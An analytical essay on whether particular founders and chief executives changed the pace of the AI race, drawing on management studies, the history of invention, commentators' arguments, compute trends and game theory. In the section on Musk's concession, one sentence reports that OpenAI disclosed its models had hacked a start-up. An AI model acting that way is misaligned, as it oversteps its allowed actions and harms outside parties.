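Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance under more realistic assumptions about luck, whatever the method. His original random numbers were independent of each other, but real luck can last for years. A new chief executive may inherit a predecessor's successful product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, lawsuits over an old fault. In Carrier Management (2015), Fitza noted that the average chief executive serves only about four years, which may be too short for luck to even out.

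Quigley and Graffin concede that they haven't solved this problem but expect such luck to cancel out across many chief executives. It wouldn't cancel out in this measure, because luck raises some records and lowers others. Unless it happens to favour weak executives, it widens the spread that the method attributes to the people in charge.

Shuffling executives' terms deals with lasting luck better, because a long boom fits the shuffled terms about as well as the real ones. Berry and Fowler applied this test to nearly 600 large American companies and found that chief executives had a statistically significant effect on only one of nine measures, cash holdings. Their simulations suggest that the test would usually detect an effect of 15 per cent but could easily miss one of 5 per cent, so their result fits Fitza's estimate better than Quigley and Graffin's. However, they generally measured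 growth from the previous year, which may hide the effect of an executive who raised profits once and kept them there, so the result is not decisive.

Even if chief executives all perform alike, the job may still matter, because companies may be choosing equally able people and a randomly chosen replacement could do much worse. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, give a reason to doubt that companies choose so well. They measured how share prices react when chief executives die, and found that the deaths of old chief executives tend to raise their companies' value. The reactions also predict later operating performance, which suggests that shareholders had judged the executives correctly. They conclude that many chief executives reduce the value of their companies.

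*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examines what happened at 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 when chief executives were in hospital, so its results don't depend on who succeeded them. A chief executive's absence had a significant effect on profitability and investment, while the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) cites an earlier version in which more than 30 days in hospital within a year lowered the return on assets by about one percentage point. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled people. But a permanent replacement might have done just as well as the original chief executive, since the study only measures the effect of a temporary absence.

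### Founders and early staff

Founders seem harder to replace than hired managers. Becker and Hvide first compared each of 205 Norwegian companies whose majority owner had died with a similar company, started in the same year, whose founder had lived. The companies that lost their owner had still not recovered four or five years later. Becker and Hvide later expanded the study to 73,000 firms and 1,500 deaths among people who had owned at least 10 per cent at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Small start-ups often closed. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), reports that sales at larger ones fell by about 60 per cent on average.

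Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who hadn't, to separate the effect of losing a founder from the disruption that follows any leader's death. The founders' deaths did much more damage. A founder's death also lowered a start-up's chance of being in the top tenth by sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average chance of 10 per cent.

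Most of these firms had only a few employees, so a "larger" firm could still be small. In the early study, Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth of firms, which had more than eight employees, but these firms varied so much that the study could have missed a real effect.

Losing an early employee, like losing a founder, can do a start-up lasting harm. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied premature deaths among employees of American start-ups. The death of someone who had joined in the first year reduced revenue and employment for at least ten years, while the death of a later recruit did little, short-lived damage. Founders may therefore be hard to replace partly because of knowledge that early employees share, such as the technical experience that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI.

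### A field after its star dies

When a company loses a key person, its rivals can benefit. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how research areas changed after a leading life scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area, but other scientists published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths, non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6 per cent on average.

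Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living star. They also needed funding and acceptance in areas where the star's allies might control both. In such a field, losing the most productive person can speed up some of the work. But the study counts papers and citations in academic biology, and more papers may not bring a particular treatment closer.

### Simultaneous invention

The oldest evidence that individuals are replaceable comes from lists of inventions that several people made independently at nearly the same time. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases in their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Four astronomers observed sunspots around 1611, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody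 will put them together.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, analysed 264 cases of independent discovery in 1961. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. The discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of the cases, and were spread over a decade or more in about a third. In those slower cases, even a replaceable discoverer may have brought the discovery forward by years.

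Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, cites the best-known pairs of independent discoverers, Newton and Leibniz for calculus and Darwin and Wallace for natural selection. He infers that any number of people could have had Altman's or Amodei's success if they had got there first. Such pairs are weak evidence for so general a claim, because a list that includes only duplicated discoveries can't show how common duplication is.

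Merton's numbers still give some evidence about the missing cases. In 1963, the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's numbers with those expected if each possible discovery had one discoverer on average and chance alone decided which had none, one or several. The proportion with k discoverers would then be e⁻¹/k!.

| Independent discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
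|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In this model, 58 per cent of the discoveries made had only one discoverer. If a randomly chosen discoverer had never been born, there would be a 63 per cent chance that somebody else made the same discovery. The model fits well up to four discoverers but predicts too few cases with five or more. Some discoveries were probably much more likely to be made than others, so the average of 63 per cent would be too low for those and too high for the rest.

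Merton thought the true figure was higher, because scientists abandon work when they learn that someone else has finished first, and their unfinished work is never listed. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that many entries grouped together inventions that were only loosely alike. If he was right, the lists overstate how replaceable inventors are.

Merton also found that about 30 other scientists had, between them, independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries. One person can therefore do the work of many, even if others could have made each discovery. If Kelvin had never lived, most of these discoveries would still have been made, though some would have come later.

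### Leaders who skipped the queue

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda compares a leader with the person who would most likely have got the job instead. Organisations that promote people through a long series of posts tend to remove anyone unusual, so the final candidates resemble each other and it matters little which one gets the job. Mukunda calls these leaders "filtered". An unfiltered leader, who skipped most of those posts, differs more from the likely alternative and may be much better or much worse.

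He tested the idea on American presidents and found that those with little experience in senior office, such as Abraham Lincoln, tended to come near the top or bottom of historians' rankings, with more experienced presidents nearer the middle. The sample is small, and historians may give extreme ratings to presidents who governed in extreme times. But the idea could help explain why Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, where parties and elections filter candidates. Jones and Olken also found somewhat larger effects among autocrats who had seized power than among other autocrats, though that evidence was inconclusive.

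Sundar Pichai spent 11 years at Google before he became its chief executive, so he is a filtered leader. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg helped found the companies they run. Mukunda's theory predicts that replacing any of these founders would change more than replacing Pichai, but it doesn't predict the direction of the change, since an unusual leader may be unusually cautious. Investors and customers also filter founders after the fact, by letting most startups fail.

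### From ordinary firms to AI companies

The studies of chief executives and founders measure company performance, which can change a lot without much effect on the industry. Suppose a company with a quarter of the market loses its founder and then 60 per cent of its sales. The lost sales make up 15 per cent of the market, but if rivals pick up four-fifths of them, total sales fall by only 3 per cent. AI companies could also hire a struggling rival's researchers and buy the chips it no longer needed.

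Profit is also a poor measure of speed. A chief executive who doubles spending on data centres may lower profits for years while speeding up the whole field. Investment is a more relevant measure for the AI race, but the findings on it are mixed. Bennedsen and colleagues found that chief executives affect investment in Danish firms, most of them small or medium-sized, while Berry and Fowler found no effect in large American firms.

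AI companies have some of the features that made individuals matter more in these studies. They are growing fast and depend on scarce skills, and several founders still run the companies they started. But they are thousands of times larger than a typical Norwegian start-up, and Becker and Hvide didn't find an effect in firms with more than eight employees. The results for autocrats suggest that Zuckerberg, whom no shareholder can outvote, has more scope to influence his company than Pichai does. This is only an analogy, since dictators don't have to compete for customers.

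AI companies also provide too few cases to run any of these tests. Berry and Fowler could not tell any National Football League coach from an average one using his first four seasons, even though American football has clear scores and long records. Most leading AI companies have had the same person in charge since ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's few days without Altman in 2023 were too short to affect any yearly figure.

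## Individuals or structural forces: what commentators argue

There are too few AI companies for statistical tests, so commentators argue from single episodes and long trends. Some blame or credit particular people for the speed of the race, while others think it would have gone much the same way under different leaders. They rarely say how many months of difference they think a leader makes, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

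### The charge against OpenAI's founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, makes the harshest accusation. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He believed that people who worried about AI had been growing more cooperative, and that Musk had destroyed this by turning the discussion to who would own the technology. He added that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else as important in their lives.

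In the forum discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a commenter who broadly agreed with criticism of OpenAI suggested three ways the company might have caused damage. It created a second leading laboratory, and two are harder to coordinate than one. It encouraged people to think that AI research should be open to everybody. It also drew in competitors and investors by publishing its methods for building GPT models and its scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The commenter conceded that most of this would presumably have happened eventually, but argued that "OpenAI made it happen faster."

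That is a much smaller claim than Yudkowsky's. If OpenAI only hurried a race that was coming anyway, the world lost some time to prepare, but it may have lost far more if OpenAI destroyed a real chance of cooperation. Another commenter doubted that cooperation would have survived the next six years even without OpenAI. By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, and Facebook and Baidu had opened AI labs, so whatever cooperation existed covered only part of the field.

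Other people accept that OpenAI mattered but think it did good. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI's products, which were useful but made obvious mistakes, let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that DeepMind had more resources and could have scaled up a model like GPT-3 faster if it had built one first, which would have given the world less time between learning what powerful AI would look like and having it.

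Yudkowsky's standard for blaming others also applies to him. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI partly in response to DeepMind. Almost any event has a long chain of people behind it, so being in the chain is weak evidence of how much a person affected the outcome. It matters more whether DeepMind would have found another investor, and how soon.

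### Musk's concession

Musk has since accepted part of the charge. In an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic, which he considered the current leader, had then split off from it. He said these actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* gives the same account. According to MyJoyOnline, he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up, so he wasn't reacting to that news.

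Musk's next remark weakens the confession. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI", he said, so a person could either be sad about it or "join the club". If AI would have arrived at about the same time without him, his choice in 2015 made little difference. But if he sped it up, that choice mattered, and starting xAI in 2023 may have sped it up further. He can consistently believe that AI was coming anyway and that he hurried it, but only the first belief helps to justify joining the club.

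Musk's admission is better evidence than his excuse because it goes partly against his interest, though it also flatters him by making him the origin of the industry. In 2026 he said he would have created a nonprofit like OpenAI "with or without" Altman or Greg Brockman (Robertson, 2026, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*). By that account, only his co-founders were replaceable. But Altman proposed the project to him in May 2015, and Musk was suing both men when he made the claim.

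Musk also told The Economist that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman. If he is right, a dispute between a few people led to the founding of one of today's leading AI developers. Some split seems likely to have happened anyway, because OpenAI's staff could raise money elsewhere, but a later one might not have included people who had just built GPT-3.

Musk says he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, but he thinks its leaders can influence its dangers. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports that he wants the leading companies to hold a call about safety every few weeks and to give each other a week or two to inspect new models before release. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he would include Chinese companies.

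### Publicity and a feud

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that Altman's publicity pushed large companies to fund OpenAI's rivals. The timing makes this plausible. Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion.

But both companies also sell computing power, and Anthropic needed a lot of it. The companies could see how popular ChatGPT was without listening to Altman, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave them a reason to find a partner too. Minutes showing that Amazon's executives discussed Altman's predictions would support Patel's claim much better than the dates do. Without such evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of Altman's salesmanship from that of the product.

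In the report carried by The Indian Express, Reuters calls the tension between Altman and Amodei the "driving force" of the AI revolution. Its best evidence is the rumour about Claude that hurried ChatGPT's release. Reuters also describes personal hostility. Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements deceptive, and at a summit in India the two men refused to join hands when the prime minister asked everyone on stage to do so.

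The hostility is well documented, but its effect on the pace of competition is not. Reuters reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans to go public. An analyst it quotes says the first company to list can set the standard for how AI developers report their finances, which would be a commercial reason to hurry even if the two chief executives liked each other. The companies use different accounting methods, and OpenAI says Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars.

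A feud could still affect decisions that money doesn't explain. For example, Altman and Amodei might reject an agreement that would benefit both companies, because neither trusts the other to keep it. Their quick agreement in September on outside evaluators suggests they can cooperate on some things despite disliking each other.

### Competition selects technologies

On the structural side, one commenter discussing Yudkowsky's charge thought that the race was already out of control and that nobody knew all the competitors. The commenter also asked whether OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 had really escalated the race more than DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. If several companies would each produce such a shock every few years, removing one would not stop the others.

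The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more general argument in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, describing a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Countries and companies can choose among many technologies and ways of organising themselves, but some choices make them richer or better armed. Those that make these choices grow or conquer others, while the rest copy them or decline. Over time, competition narrows the range of technologies that survive, whatever the individuals involved prefer.

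Japan illustrates how a government could hold back a military technology for two centuries while it faced little competition, but not once stronger rivals appeared. Its rulers sharply restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, when the country was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan bought modern weapons and reorganised its army within a few decades.

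Dafoe thinks determinism works better over long periods and large populations than up close, where people's choices are easier to see. His theory therefore supports predicting that competing companies and states will adopt useful AI, but not whether they will do so in 2022 or 2025, or which company will lead. A founder who sped up the race by two years would be barely noticeable over such long periods, but those two years could matter enormously to someone trying to make AI safe.

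Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause looks like an example of Dafoe's mechanism, since the company feared falling behind. But selection among AI companies is still weak, because investors support companies that lose billions of dollars, and Meta can use income from its social networks to fund years of disappointing models. A chief executive with enough money can ignore competition for longer than a simple version of the theory implies.

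### Finding a fork and creating one

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished two kinds of people who change events. An "eventful" person happens to be at a fork in the road when one choice has large consequences. Hook's example is the Dutch boy who puts his finger in a leaking dike, which anyone there could have done. An "event-making" person helps create the fork through unusual intelligence, will or character.

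Altman's decision to launch ChatGPT was eventful. OpenAI already planned to release a chatbot, so whoever ran the company that month would have faced much the same choice. The founding of OpenAI is a better candidate for an event-making decision, because in 2015 no other well-funded nonprofit laboratory was competing with Google.

To describe timing, Hook's image of forking roads must also allow the roads to rejoin. If OpenAI had waited three months and launched a chatbot with GPT-4, events would have nearly returned to their actual path by the spring of 2023. But a small decision can also keep two paths apart for decades. The Dutch boy needed no special talent to save the town. Talent is therefore some evidence of how replaceable a person was, but little evidence of how long their effect lasts.

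Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, describes a pattern that fits both individual and structural explanations. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that each new laboratory set out to be safer than the one before. DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman wanted to be more responsible than DeepMind, Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough, and Musk started xAI after years of warning about extinction.

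Each of these companies needed particular founders, but those founders shared a motive. As long as people who worry about AI can raise money and don't trust the existing developers, some of them will probably start another company. The pattern Mallaby describes therefore makes it less likely that Google would have gone long without a serious rival if any one founder had been absent. It also suggests that fear of AI did much to create the competitors that then sped up its development.

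The Economist gives individuals a more limited role, mainly in bringing inventions to a mass market. It cites a 2023 paper by Shari Eli and colleagues, who found that Ford's Model T largely explains why Americans were the first to adopt cars widely. The magazine concludes from such cases that tycoons are necessary for innovation. But a technology may need somebody to finance and sell it without needing any particular person. The magazine also chose its cases from technologies that succeeded, so it can't tell how often technologies failed for lack of a tycoon.

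The magazine then ranked five leading figures from each of 11 waves of American technology, from railways to the internet, by company size, control over the company and personal wealth. Ford came first. Musk was eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of their other businesses, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were in the bottom half. The ranking counts employees, and AI laboratories have few, so it measures economic weight much better than influence over the speed of AI.

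### Training compute and the capability index

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, had grown four- to fivefold a year for leading models since 2010. Its data run to May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and show no obvious acceleration at the end of 2022. Growth might have accelerated then if ChatGPT had changed the whole field at once.

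This supports the structural view, but less strongly than it seems to. Data centres take years to plan and build, so much of the money that followed ChatGPT could not have affected a training run by May 2024. The growth might also have slowed without the launch. Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that spent $40 million on a run in 2022 would spend about $1.3 billion in 2026. Investors might have refused to pay so much without proof that customers wanted the product. A straight line on the chart could therefore mean either that the launch had no effect or that it kept the growth going.

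Epoch AI estimates that progress on its capability index sped up in about April 2024, 16 or 17 months after ChatGPT's release. The best score then began to rise by about 15 points a year, compared with about 8 before. The most obvious explanation is reasoning models, along with the greater use of reinforcement learning to train them. But OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024, so either the estimated date is a few months early or something else contributed.

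Investment could also explain the delay. ChatGPT attracted funding that paid for researchers and experiments, and better models followed. The index can't separate the effect of this funding from that of a new method researchers would have found anyway, let alone separate Altman's contribution from that of the scientists who developed reasoning models.

Even under the most generous assumptions, the November launch had a small effect. Suppose ChatGPT caused the entire increase of 7 points a year, and a GPT-4 chatbot would have caused the same increase three months later. The early launch would then have added 7 points a year for a quarter of a year, or 1.75 points, which is about six weeks of progress at the faster rate.

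### How quickly others catch up

The time competitors take to match a leader roughly indicates how replaceable the leader's products are. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights were about a year behind the best closed models. A year later its estimate was about three months, and its 2026 estimate is four months. Some of the change comes from the method, since the first estimate used individual benchmarks and the later ones used the capability index.

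Rivals to OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared even sooner than the old one-year lag would have suggested.

| Developer and model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Lite preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba, QwQ preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

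Anthropic, at least, was reacting to OpenAI's success, so research from before the launch is better evidence than these intervals. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1. In August 2024, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how to improve a model's answers by letting it compute longer.

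Even this evidence isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because journalists reported in November 2023 that it had a secret reasoning project. But the reports contained little technical detail, and DeepSeek's method was already good enough to publish three months later. OpenAI probably brought reasoning models forward by several months, but it is hard to argue that it brought them forward by several years.

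These comparisons concern companies, so they provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI would have built o1 under another chief executive. They also can't show that the steady trend would continue if all the leaders made different choices at once. Chipmakers, for example, spent decades planning their factories around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every two years, and their belief in the trend helped to keep it going.

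### "If we do not, someone else will"

Altman used this argument when he proposed OpenAI to Musk, and Amodei uses a version of it when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Musk seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In August, Landymore (2026) criticised Musk's latest reason why his own company had to build powerful AI first, in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

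The argument that someone else will build AI anyway is sound when another developer is able and willing to do the same thing at about the same time, and would do it only if the first developer didn't. The last condition often fails. OpenAI didn't replace Google in 2015, because Google carried on, and Anthropic and xAI didn't replace it either. Each founder could truthfully say that someone else would build AI anyway, but each new company added a competitor.

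The argument can also be true of each developer individually but misleading about developers as a group. If five companies are about to launch similar products, any one can withdraw with little effect because four remain, but if all five withdraw for the same reason, nobody launches.

In other cases the prediction is self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to launch a risky model, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

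| One developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival waits | Its payoff if the rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 |
| Launch | 8 | 4 |

If the rival launches with probability p, waiting is worth 10 − 8p on average and launching is worth 8 − 4p, so waiting is better when p is below 50 per cent. Two developers who trust each other will both wait and get 10 each. If each thinks the other will probably launch, both will launch and get 4 each. Each can then point to the other's launch as proof that it was right to launch, although neither wanted to go first.

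If launching alone were worth 12, launching would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so "someone else will" would be a correct prediction about any rival who thought the same way. Both would still end up with 4 when they could have had 10. In the original example, an executive might change the outcome by reassuring a rival, but changing it here would take an enforceable agreement or different rewards.

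Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has made several objections to the argument. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she points out that people often hold back from technologies that look valuable, such as human genetic modification, some medical research and nuclear power. She also thinks that AI researchers, including those in other countries, may be easier to persuade of the danger than people assume.

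In a May 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace questioned whether AI is an arms race. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everybody, so the fear that a neighbour will run is a poor reason to run first. In an ordinary arms race, losing may be much worse than racing. But if the winner's AI could kill everyone, including the winner, slightly better odds of winning may not be worth the extra danger.

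Her examples of restraint show that competition doesn't force people to develop everything useful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him instead of hurrying to catch up, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. An individual can break a rule without starting a race if rivals see no large reward in following.

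AI is harder to restrain than the technologies in Grace's examples, because companies can make billions of dollars from it within a few years and governments want it for their armed forces. The restraint in those examples also came largely from laws, professional rules and public disapproval, so they are better evidence for collective limits than for one company holding back alone. Her thin-ice analogy persuades only people who think the danger is serious, and an executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand will mostly focus on the potential gains.

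### Who gains from each story

Executives can benefit from either explanation. A founder who seems to direct history finds it easier to raise money and recruit researchers. When people ask about the risks, the same founder can say that the technology was inevitable. The Economist noted in July that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

Warnings of disaster can be useful to companies too. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said AI could lead to human extinction. Such warnings imply that the technology is powerful, which may impress investors. But they also give governments a reason to restrict the companies, which makes them risky as advertising. Some of the founders also gave similar warnings before they had anything to sell.

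Critics and journalists have their own reasons to prefer personal stories. A feud between two men is easier to write about than chip prices, and campaigners need someone to persuade or blame. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, which benefits from the idea that competition leaves companies little choice, but he had published his theory years earlier.
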